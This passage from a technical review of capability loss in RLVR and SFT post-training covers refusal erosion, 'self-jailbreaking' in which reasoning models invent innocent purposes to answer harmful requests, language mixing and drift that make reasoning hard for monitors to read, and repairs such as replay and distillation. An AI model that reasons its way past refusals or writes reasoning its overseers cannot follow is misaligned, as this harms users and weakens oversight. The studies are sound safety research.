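Most of the controlled results come from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In the table, the second column covers reinforcement learning without a new round of SFT, and the third covers SFT, alone or followed by reinforcement learning.

| Ability | Reinforcement learning alone | With SFT | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, coding and planning after maths training | Usually improves | Mixed; coding fell in the controlled test | Moderate; better formatting may explain some gains |
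| General knowledge | Little change or a small fall | Larger falls, depending on settings | Moderate; several teams agree on the direction |
| Visual perception | Segmentation fell by 7.6 points; most other tests improved | Unclear, because published models had mixed training | Weak; one controlled run |
| Following instructions | No change or a small fall; one fall of 5.5 points | Usually a larger fall | Moderate on direction, weak on size |
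| Admitting that a needed tool is missing | Much worse | Also worse in models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | Moderate; the reinforcement-learning results come from one 7B model |
| Declining unanswerable questions | Much worse when the reward covers only correct answers | Recognition of true theorems fell to zero after SFT on counterexamples alone | Strong for small models trained on maths |
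| Calibration | More overconfident | Little direct evidence | Moderate; two models, one of them poorly calibrated from the start |

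## Checking refusals of harmful requests and the readability of reasoning

In the available tests, RLVR alone weakened refusals of harmful requests only slightly, while SFT on long reasoning often weakened them severely. There is less evidence about the readability of reasoning, because few studies measured it both before and after training.

### Refusals after RLVR and after SFT

Cho and colleagues compared eight fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with their starting models. Six had been trained with RLVR on maths or code, and two with SFT on reasoning examples. Each model received 1,418 prompts: 1,000 varied harmful requests from the BeaverTails collection, 178 requests for hate speech, 100 that raised physical dangers, 100 other harmful questions, and 40 on polarising subjects such as immigration. One automatic grader scored each response from 0 (safe) to 4, and a second classified it as harmful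 or not.

The share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3 points after RLVR and rose by 25 points after SFT. Cho and colleagues concluded that RLVR maintains a model's safety guardrails, but the individual results support a weaker claim. The last column counts every prompt equally:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful on BeaverTails, before and after | Change over all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
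| Qwen2.5 7B base | RLVR, maths | 26.1% / 28.2% | +2.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | RLVR, maths (GRPO) | 62.6% / 52.6% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | RLVR, maths (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% / 38.0% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RLVR, maths | 14.3% / 17.1% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3% / 14.9% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | RLVR, maths | 9.9% / 15.7% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9% / 27.5% | +15.2 |
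| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9% / 50.3% | +34.3 |

The average fall in harmful answers comes entirely from the two runs from Qwen2.5-Math. That model answered most BeaverTails requests harmfully before training, so it had few refusals to lose. Its lower rate afterwards may not mean more refusals, because the second grader counts vague or very short answers as harmless. The other four RLVR models all became slightly more harmful, by 2.4 points on average.

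The 32-billion-parameter RLVR model gave 58 more harmful responses to the 1,000 BeaverTails requests than its starting model, an increase of nearly four standard errors. The first grader's average score also rose, from 1.09 to 1.35. On the other four sets combined, the model gave one fewer harmful response than its starting model. The paper's significance test could not detect the BeaverTails increase because it pooled all six RLVR models, and large falls in two of them outweighed the increases in the rest.

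SFT still did much more damage than RLVR to the same 32-billion-parameter model, but the comparison is uneven. The RLVR model's accuracy on AIME maths questions rose only from 13.3% to 16.7%, or one more question out of 30, while the SFT models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. The SFT models also came from other teams and used different data. s1.1 learned from about 1,000 examples and OpenThinker from about 114,000, yet s1.1 became far more harmful, so the content of the examples probably matters a great deal.

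Chen and colleagues made a better-matched comparison, in which GRPO preserved far more than SFT. But to measure performance on other tasks, they averaged results from two safety tests with maths, so the average could hide a modest loss of safety.

Cho and colleagues' theory predicts no change in safety when safety is unrelated to success. They suggest that this condition holds when the reward is zero outside the trained task. It holds trivially for harmful requests, which have no correct maths answer. Yet the measured changes on BeaverTails ranged from −24.6 to +5.8 points. The most likely cause is that maths updates affect shared weights, which the theory omits.

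The prompt format can also affect how harmful a model's responses are. Cho and colleagues used a bare template that ended with "Let's think step by step", with no system message. When they removed that sentence, the 32-billion-parameter RLVR model's harmfulness scores changed. A team should therefore test refusals in the format its users will encounter.

### When a model reasons its way past a refusal

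Yong and Bach (2025) report much larger losses in *Self-Jailbreaking*. They sent 313 plainly harmful requests, with no tricks, to nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. These models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the earlier models used as a baseline. In many cases, the model's reasoning first described the request as harmful and then gave it an invented innocent purpose, such as research or fiction.

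These results say little about reinforcement learning alone. Five of the nine models had been through SFT on reasoning examples and a sixth through both kinds of training, while the training of a seventh is unknown. Yong and Bach list the remaining two as trained only by reinforcement learning, but neither has a clean baseline:

- Nemotron-Research-Reasoning started from a model that had already been through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Yong and Bach acknowledge that they compared it with an earlier Qwen model instead.
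- UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL is the GRPO model that Huan and colleagues trained from Qwen3-14B-Base. Yong and Bach list its starting point only as "Qwen3". If they used the finished chat model as the baseline, the gap includes safety training that the GRPO model never had.

They also defined harm more strictly, counting an answer as harmful if it contained even one non-trivial detail about how to carry out the request. Cho and colleagues' second grader required an unambiguous and substantial example, so the rates in the two studies are not directly comparable.

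*Self-Jailbreaking* is more informative about what the models had lost. Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, and the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. Every request was harmful, though, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%.

A further experiment offers better evidence that the knowledge survived. Yong and Bach found a direction in a 7-billion-parameter model's activations that tracks the model's estimate of how harmful a request is. Sentences that excused a request lowered this signal, while alternative sentences generated at the same point left it almost unchanged. When the researchers raised the signal again partway through the reasoning, the model refused more often. The model could therefore still refuse, but its reasoning had overridden that ability.

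This explanation is only partial, because reasoning of this kind preceded just 20% to 60% of the harmful answers. Yong and Bach also cite a finding by Jiang and colleagues that reasoning models become substantially safer when they answer without reasoning first. Testing refusals with reasoning switched on and off can therefore show whether the model has lost its habit of refusing or its reasoning overrides that habit.

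A refusal test needs enough prompts to detect a small rise in harmful responses. If 10% of responses are harmful, the standard error on 100 prompts is 3 percentage points, so a test that size could easily miss an increase like the one in the 32-billion-parameter model. The test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

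### Mixing languages

Readable reasoning lets a user check an answer and lets a monitor spot a harmful plan before the model acts on it. The monitor is often a weaker model, so Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) argue in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that developers should also judge reasoning models by how their reasoning affects weaker models that read it.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning despite a KL penalty with a beta of 0.001. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run. The penalty therefore kept the model close to a recent version of itself, which could already have mixed languages.

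DeepSeek-AI later used a 7-billion-parameter model to test its reward for writing in the target language. Without the reward, the model gradually mixed languages more. With it, language consistency stayed stable, maths scores were about the same as without it, and coding scores were slightly lower.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured how often models switched between Chinese and English on a Chinese version of MATH-500. The first two columns of results show how often a model switched, and the last shows how much of its text was not in Chinese:

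| Model | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Text in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

The four models trained by RLVR (the last two rows and the two QwQ rows) mixed languages on more problems than the two that had been through only SFT and RLHF. Contrary to DeepSeek's account, R1-Zero switched languages less often than R1, although more of R1-Zero's text was in the other language. Li and colleagues suggest that this discrepancy may arise because they always took the most likely next token. These models almost never switched languages when prompted in English.

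Li and colleagues also tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model during GRPO training on maths. The share of its responses that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100%. At first, mixed responses earned higher rewards than single-language ones, so GRPO reinforced them. By step 1,200, single-language responses scored higher (0.61 against 0.56), but mixing kept spreading, so a reward advantage can explain only the early part of the rise. They call their claim that RLVR causes mixing preliminary because they could not compare training stages under controlled conditions.

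It is also unclear whether mixing languages helps a model reason. When Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from using English on Chinese prompts, its accuracy fell by 5.6 points on MATH-500 but rose on Chinese university entrance exam questions. *Logic-RL* (2025) reports that responses with mixed languages earned lower rewards on logic puzzles. Blocking tokens can itself disrupt a model that has learned to switch languages, so the 5.6-point loss may be larger than the loss from training the model to use one language from the start.

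Rewarding a model for reasoning in a particular language works well for languages used in training but less well for others. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), models trained with such a reward in one language reasoned in that language in 94.9% of their responses to prompts written in it. For prompts in other languages, they reasoned in the prompt's language only 35.0% of the time and in their training language 51.0% of the time. The starting model must also use the desired language occasionally, or the reward has nothing to reinforce.

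### Reasoning that drifts from ordinary language

Reasoning can stay in English and still become hard to follow. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (October 2026), Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller define language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for prompt $x$. Drift becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that a person might write.

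They prove that a reward for the final answer alone sets no limit on drift. They imagine a model that gives the right answer after the least human-like reasoning possible. Blending more and more of this model into the starting model never lowers the reward, while drift grows without limit. SFT does limit drift, because it fits the model to a fixed set of examples, but the limit can be high if the examples are hard to read. The theorem doesn't show that training tends to produce extreme drift, and it doesn't cover runs with a reference penalty.

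Sullivan and Koller then trained three small base models on GSM8K word problems, using SFT on written solutions and RLVR with DAPO, five times each. To measure readability, they cut each piece of reasoning short at ten points and asked three other small models to guess the answer it was leading to, without seeing the question. In the last two columns, a negative number means that the RLVR model's reasoning was harder to follow than the SFT model's:

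| Model | Accuracy before | After RLVR | After SFT | Readability gap, best checkpoints | Readability gap at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

They attribute the difference to how much each model had to learn. Before training, on problems where Qwen gave an answer and then continued with new questions, its first answer was right 41% of the time, but the scoring script read only its last answer. About two-thirds of Qwen's gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could rarely solve the problems and had to learn new behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models that also differ in family, size and final accuracy.

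The experiment compares the RLVR models with SFT models that had learned directly from written solutions, so it doesn't show that RLVR made any model less readable than it was before training. The test may also penalise clear reasoning that reaches its main calculation late. Llama's RLVR model often restated the facts before calculating, which would make the answer harder to guess from the first half of its reasoning.

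Some of the model's errors were real, though. It wrote "2 - 25 = 23" for a problem in which a person has 2 fewer jewels than someone with 25. The equation is wrong but the final answer is right, so the response is rewarded as fully correct. Still, Sullivan and Koller say that none of the reasoning in their experiment became as unreadable as some text from much larger models.

A second test gave the partial reasoning to models from other runs with the same starting model and training method. For Llama and Gemma, RLVR models were worse than SFT models at interpreting one another's reasoning, which suggests that each RLVR run had changed the reasoning in a different way. A model from another run may therefore not be a reliable monitor. Qwen showed the opposite pattern.

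### Does keeping language readable limit the reward?

Sullivan and Koller also prove that loosening any limit on drift allows a higher maximum reward. They suggest that developers may therefore have to accept less readable reasoning to make models more capable, which is a much stronger claim than the one they prove.

The policy with the highest possible reward always gives the best answer, so it gives every other answer zero probability. Because people sometimes give those other answers, the policy's drift is infinite even if all its reasoning is in plain English. The theorem follows from this certainty and doesn't require any change in how readable the reasoning is.

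The proof doesn't say how much reward a given limit costs, but a simple case suggests that the cost can be tiny. Suppose a policy keeps the wording of people's good and bad solutions and only makes the good ones more common. If people write a good solution with probability $h$ and the policy does so with a higher probability $q$, the drift is

$$h\ln\frac{h}{q}+(1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-q}\ \le\ \ln\frac{1}{1-q}.$$

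With $h$ at 90%, the policy reaches 99% accuracy with 0.14 nats of drift and 99.99% with 0.60. Even if people almost never solve the problem, 99% accuracy requires at most 4.6 nats (ln 100), which averages less than 0.005 nats per token over a 1,000-token response. The calculation shows that a readable, highly accurate policy with little drift can exist, but not that training would produce it.

Sullivan and Koller argue that hard problems are different. If people usually fail at a problem, they say, a model that kept its reasoning human-like would have to pair right answers with wrong reasoning, which would change what the words mean. But the model could instead write the rare, sound solution more often. Their measure counts an unusual proof in clear English as drift, even though a reader could follow it.

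They did not test this theorem. They say the lower scores under DeepSeek's language reward are consistent with it, but maths scores barely changed in that test. They also cite Jose (2025), who found that removing unreadable passages from frontier models' reasoning considerably reduced performance. This suggests that the models were using those passages, though they could perhaps have learned to do the same reasoning in readable text.

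None of these studies compared readability with and without a KL penalty while keeping everything else the same. In theory, a penalty towards a fixed, readable reference model should help keep reasoning readable, because it applies to every word of the reasoning on training prompts, while the reward applies only to the answer. R1-Zero is a poor test of this because its reference model kept changing.

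A team can measure the effect directly by applying the partial-reasoning test to the starting model and to later checkpoints, using the same reader models each time. Logging the share of text in the intended language would catch language mixing, but not an error like "2 - 25 = 23". Someone has to read a sample of the responses that the checking program marked correct to find such errors.

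## Preventing and repairing losses

A team can address capability loss before, during or after a training run. Prevention has to start before anyone knows which skills will suffer. Repair can target a measured loss, but it usually requires an earlier copy of the model, so saving the starting model and regular checkpoints is worthwhile whatever else the team plans.

### Choosing the mixture of tasks

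Rewards and KL penalties act only on training prompts, so the most direct way to protect a skill is to include prompts that use it and reward good answers. For example, Shi and colleagues restored much of a model's tendency to answer "I don't know" by making 10% of its training problems unanswerable.

Searching for the best proportions of training data may not be worth much compute. Phan and colleagues compared an even mixture with MoDoMoDo, which trains several full-size trial models to predict the best mixture. Their 3-billion-parameter vision-language model averaged 31.4 on six benchmarks before training, 51.5 after training on the even mixture, and 52.9 with the mixture MoDoMoDo chose.

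Leaving certain prompts out of a training stage can also prevent losses. In early experiments for *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that keeping maths prompts in the RLHF stage lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME by 2%. They suspected that their reward model judged maths less reliably than a checking program would, so they moved those prompts to a later stage.

### Making the starting model harder to damage

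Whoever trains the starting model can also prepare it for later fine-tuning. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, assume that later training will move the model by no more than some KL divergence $\rho$. They maximise the average reward of the worst policy $Q$ within that distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\pi)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[R]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

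In practice, the method replaces the average reward for each prompt with $-\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[e^{-R(y)/\lambda}]$. A very large $\lambda$ gives the ordinary average, and a smaller one puts more weight on the worst responses. The underlying theory suggests setting $\lambda$ near the reward's standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\rho}$.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model reached 73.0% on MATH-500 whether it was trained with this objective or with GRPO. SFT on 25,000 coding examples then lowered the GRPO model's score to 42.3%, while the robust model with $\lambda$ at 2 still scored 64.5%. The two gained about equally in coding. All seven values of $\lambda$ beat GRPO, though the smallest margin was only 2 points.

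The method also slowed the loss of refusals when the team fine-tuned safety-trained models on school-level maths. It beat GRPO combined with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still perform well after small changes. Adding 5% of the safety prompts to the later training data, with responses the model had written itself, helped further.

Robust training needs no extra responses, but it protects only the behaviour that its own reward covers. It could also reduce solution coverage. With $\lambda$ at 2, a model that always solves one of two problems and never the other scores 0.50 on the new objective, while a model that solves each problem half the time scores only 0.44. The two would score equally on the ordinary training objective. Teams that use this method should check pass@k as well as accuracy.

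### Replaying earlier material

InstructGPT's remedy was to keep practising next-token prediction on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The combined objective is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining text}}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the second term. This undid most of the benchmark losses, but it requires pretraining text and extra computation at every step. Plain text also gives little practice in chat habits that the model learned after pretraining.

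Phan and colleagues replayed more specific material. While training a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on reasoning problems, they mixed in image segmentation and text-reading tasks. Their method, RECAP, also adjusts how much each training objective counts:

| Training | Segmentation | Reading text in images | Visual maths (MathVerse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.1 | 39.5 | 26.3 |
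| Reasoning problems only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 40.7 |
| Even replay | 65.2 | 38.1 | 36.1 |
| Replay in proportion to dataset size | 66.8 | 37.6 | 34.8 |
| Replay from a smaller set | 64.8 | 35.5 | 37.6 |
| Even replay and a KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 34.0 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 40.8 |

Every kind of replay protected segmentation, but the simpler kinds lowered the maths score by 3 to 7 points. RECAP avoided this drop. It weights objective $k$ in proportion to $e^{s_k/5}$, where $s_k$ is the objective's average loss over the previous stretch of training divided by its average over the latest stretch, plus a measure of how much the loss fluctuates.

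It is unclear why this works so well. Late in training, the first part of the score is close to 1 for many objectives and the second is at most about 0.3, so the weights differ by only about 6%. The rule can also work against preservation by giving an old skill slightly less weight as the model gets worse at it. If the loss on that skill rises steadily by 10%, for example, the first part of its score falls to 0.91. A team could start with even replay and raise the share of any skill whose test scores fall.

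Developers who don't have the original training data can generate a substitute. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes an adaptation of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super that was trained on part of that model's published post-training data, combined with new responses from the unmodified model. Developers can choose which skills the generated data covers, such as chat or instruction following.

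### Training domains together or in sequence

When new tasks arrive over time, a team can retrain on all the tasks together or continue training the latest model on each new task. *Beyond Forgetting* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on five sequences of related puzzles, using Qwen models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Training on one task after another lowered scores on earlier tasks by an average of only 2.5 points, but the final scores were 88% of those from training on all the tasks together.

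Much of the shortfall therefore came from weaker learning. The team separated three effects: how earlier training helps a task before its own stage, how much the model learns during that stage, and what later training does to the result. The table gives each method's contribution to the final average, in points relative to plain sequential training:

| Addition to sequential training | Before the task's stage | During it | After it | Total | Final score / joint training |
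|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Replay of earlier prompts | +2.4 | +4.9 | −0.9 | +6.4 | 1.03 |
| KL penalty towards the previous model | +0.6 | −5.0 | +5.4 | +1.1 | 0.95 |
| Muon, a different optimiser | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.5 | +3.0 | 0.97 |
| Penalty on changing important weights | −1.7 | +0.4 | +2.7 | +1.4 | 0.87 |
| Updates kept away from critical directions | −3.4 | −7.9 | +2.7 | −8.5 | 0.65 |

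Prompt replay gave the best final scores but didn't reduce forgetting. The KL penalty preserved old tasks best, but weaker learning of new tasks offset nearly all of that gain. Prompt replay is therefore the better choice for a team that wants the highest average score, and the KL penalty for one that wants the least damage to old tasks. The puzzles within each sequence were similar enough that training on one usually helped the others, so these results are weak evidence about a skill as unrelated to them as French.

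Replay worked only when the current model generated new responses. On one text sequence, final accuracy was 49.9% without replay, 63.3% with fresh responses, and 47.5% with responses from an earlier policy. Shen and colleagues found that old responses did help, but they stored only correct ones and trained on them with a separate SFT term.

Wang and colleagues deliberately trained in sequence, which let them tune each stage separately. Their 8-billion-parameter model went through SFT, RLHF, reinforcement learning on instruction following, and then maths:

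| Test | After SFT | After RLHF | After instruction following | After maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, instruction following | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 |
| ArenaHard, chat | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| AIME 2025, maths | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, coding | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 |
| GPQA, science | 63.5 | 66.8 | 66.1 | 65.7 |

RLHF lowered the IFEval score by almost 21 points, because the reward model scored qualities that people like above exact compliance. The next stage raised the score above its level before RLHF. Maths training then caused no visible drop in instruction following, even without a KL penalty. These scores don't show whether training on all the domains together would have worked better.

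The best order of training stages can differ between models. Wang and colleagues got much worse results when they put instruction following before RLHF. But Yang, Liu and colleagues (*Nemotron-Cascade 2*, 2026) put it first in the successor model, because their newer form of RLHF barely affected instruction following. They also trained the model on science questions, tool use and structured output together for about 70 steps and saw no losses. They gave long-context training its own stage because mixing in other domains hurt unrelated benchmarks.

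### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and learns a correction $BA$, so the layer uses $W+BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together have 131,072 parameters, about 0.8% as many as $W$. This saves memory, but a correction with so few parameters can still change the outputs a great deal.

The GRPO model whose MATH-500 score fell from 73.0% to 42.3% was being trained to code through a rank-16 adapter. Sabbaghi and colleagues had turned to adapters because ordinary fine-tuning also caused a substantial drop. They cite earlier work on SFT in which adapters sometimes caused about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. When they used rank-64 adapters for reinforcement learning on maths, the coding score barely changed (57.4% before, 57.1% after), but there was no matching run on all the weights, so this result doesn't show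 that the adapter prevented a loss.

The more dependable benefit is that a team can switch an adapter off. If the application uses the adapter only for maths requests, the unchanged starting model handles all the others. This requires a reliable way to sort requests, and it stops working if the team merges the adapter into the main weights.

### Averaging weights

After a run, a team can move the whole model part of the way back by averaging its weights with those of the starting model:

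$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{start}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{trained}}$$

For a small weight change, setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 cuts the KL divergence from the starting model to about a quarter, but it may also remove much of the new skill. Trying several values requires no training, only running the tests on each.

In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) combined five versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each trained on one of logic, maths, code, safety or instruction following. Simply averaging their weights did worse than every method that used distillation with replay. This isn't surprising, because the average keeps only a fifth of each version's weight change.

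A more selective method, TIES, keeps the largest weight changes and drops those that conflict with the dominant direction. Merging all five specialists this way beat every trained alternative by more than 3 points. But when Qiu merged them one at a time, as if they had arrived in sequence, the merged model responded safely to only 19.6% of harmful requests, though its overall average stayed high. The conditions also favoured merging, because every specialist started from the same model and its weights had changed by at most 0.5% of their overall size.

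### Distillation from an earlier model

On-policy distillation can repair a particular skill. The trained model writes a response to a prompt that uses the skill, and a teacher, such as the starting model, scores every token. Yang and colleagues use the advantage

$$a_t=\ln\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the trained model gave a token a probability of 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.15, the advantage is −1.39, so training makes the token less likely. The method needs no answer key, and the teacher only has to score the text.

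The advantage, averaged over the trained model's tokens, is the negative of the reverse KL divergence from the teacher. Distilling from the starting model therefore works like a reference penalty without a reward, but on prompts that the team chooses for the lost skill. Qiu points out that the KL penalty in Luo and colleagues' comparison also acted on prompts from earlier tasks. This may be why it helped retention so much.

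In an example Qiu describes from earlier work, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on internal documents lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79, and distillation from the model's earlier version raised it to 83. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) uses two teachers to avoid losing the new skill during such a repair. In Qiu's summary, the original model teaches on general prompts for three steps, then a frozen copy of the specialised model teaches on its own domain for one step.

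Yang and colleagues distilled from the best earlier checkpoint for each group of skills, which for maths was the SFT model. Training usually converged within 40 to 50 steps. On difficult chat prompts, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of RLHF reached 80.7. The 52 steps don't include the training of the chat teacher, which had already been through RLHF.

Qiu tested whether it is better to distil during training or at the end. The five specialists became available one at a time. Learning from each in turn, with no protection, finished 6.2 points below learning from all five together:

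| Models the team must keep | Method | Points recovered, out of 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The previous model | Replay, with a fixed total shared by all earlier domains | 3.8 |
| The previous model | Replay, with seven steps for each earlier domain | 5.8 |
| A checkpoint from every stage | One repair stage at the end | 5.9 |

The last two methods are effectively tied, because differences below 0.46 points are within the evaluation noise. Replay during training saves storage, but the number of replay steps grows quickly with the number of stages. Seven steps per earlier domain add up to 70 over five stages and 315 over ten. Both methods tended to lower the score on the newest domain.

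Like a KL penalty, distillation does little to restore a method that the model has almost stopped using, because the model rarely samples it. In the geometry example, SFT on correct classical proofs written by the starting model would give a much stronger signal.

### Choosing a teacher

On-policy data doesn't protect old skills by itself. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained base models on maths with several methods and teachers. Each cell gives the change in maths, then the average change on seven general tests, in points:

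| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +9.8 / −4.5 | +16.0 / −2.8 |
| RLVR | +6.5 / +0.2 | +14.1 / +0.8 |
| Distillation from its own SFT-trained version | +2.2 / −2.7 | +13.0 / −4.1 |
| Distillation from its own RLVR-trained version | +6.2 / −0.2 | +14.2 / +0.8 |
| Distillation from a 14B base model | −0.8 / −1.3 | +0.2 / −1.1 |

The students generated their own responses in all three distillation rows, but those with SFT-trained teachers still showed much of their teachers' forgetting. Distilling a larger Qwen3 8B base model into Qwen2.5 7B also made the student worse at both maths and the general tests.

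That student also shows that KL on the training prompts can be misleading. Measured by a symmetric variant of KL divergence, its outputs had changed only about a seventh as much as the RLVR model's on maths, but three times as much on the general tests. Across methods, change on the general tests tracked forgetting more consistently than change on maths did, so a team that uses distillation should log divergence on general prompts too.

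In self-distillation, the teacher copy can receive information other than an example answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives it feedback such as error messages from failed code. The paper reports that this method balanced learning to code with preserving other skills better than GRPO did. SFT on the copy's responses taught the model less and caused more forgetting than self-distillation. Xu and colleagues tested a version in which the copy was given a reference solution. Four base models lost less than half a point on general tests, but their maths scores changed by only −3.0 to +1.1 points.

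### Which remedies have met in the same experiment

| Remedy | Compared with |
|---|---|
| Robust Policy Optimization | GRPO, with and without sharpness-aware minimisation |
| Pretraining text during RLHF | RLHF with only a KL penalty |
| RECAP | Three simpler kinds of replay, and replay with a KL penalty |
| Replay of earlier prompts | KL and weight penalties, restricted updates, another optimiser, joint training |
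| Distillation during training | A repair stage at the end, weight merging, joint distillation |
| Self-distillation | GRPO and SFT |
| Reinforcement learning in ordered stages | Mainly the model before each stage |
| Distillation to restore instruction following | The damaged model, with no rival repair |

The evidence for adapters and for averaging with the starting model is weaker, because these experiments don't isolate their effect on an RLVR run. The studies also use different models and measures, so comparing their results can't establish, for example, whether robust training beforehand preserves more than distillation afterwards with the same amount of compute.

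### From symptom to remedy: a worked example

In this invented example, a model's accuracy on held-out maths problems rises from 40% to 55% after RLVR on maths. Its score on 500 instruction-following prompts falls from 82% to 76%, and its pass@64 on 200 held-out maths problems falls from 85% to 78%.

The team first draws fresh responses from both models, to remove answers that changed by chance. It finds 40 instructions that the starting model nearly always follows and the trained model usually doesn't. It also finds 20 maths problems that only the starting model solved within 64 attempts. It then applies the same checks to both groups:

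| Check | Instructions, out of 40 | Maths problems, out of 20 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore with a more lenient parser and a longer length limit | 15 recover | 1 recovers | Format or length |
| Draw several hundred more responses at several temperatures | 16 sometimes succeed | 12 sometimes succeed | Rare sampling |
| Supply the opening of a correct response from the starting model | 5 succeed | 5 succeed | A method the model can still finish but almost never starts |
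| No check recovers a correct response | 4 | 2 | Possible real loss |

The remedy for the 15 instructions in the first row depends on what users would see. If the script mistakenly counted the model's private reasoning as part of the answer, the team fixes the script. If users would see the broken format, a short round of reinforcement learning that rewards following the instructions is a better choice.

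The model still occasionally follows 16 of the other instructions, and both reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation can make those responses more likely. Distillation from the starting model is a sensible first attempt because it needs no new reward. If the team already plans another maths run, it can mix instruction-following prompts into that run instead.

For the 12 maths problems that the model now rarely solves, the team can replay stored correct solutions alongside GRPO. The team can do the same for the five problems that the model can solve once it is given the opening of a solution, since it would almost never write that opening on its own. Distilling maths from the starting model would be riskier, because it could also pull accuracy back towards 40%.

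The remaining four instructions and two problems are too few to justify a special repair. If there were many more, the team would look for the checkpoint where the model started failing them and restart training from just before it, with the missing skill added to the training mixture. If a restart would take too much compute, the team could reteach the skill with SFT on the starting model's correct responses, using a low learning rate and including some of the new maths data.

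Each repair is another round of training and can cause new losses, so the team reruns every test afterwards, including the refusal tests. The stage that raised the IFEval score of Wang and colleagues' model by 40 points also lowered its chat score by 2 points.
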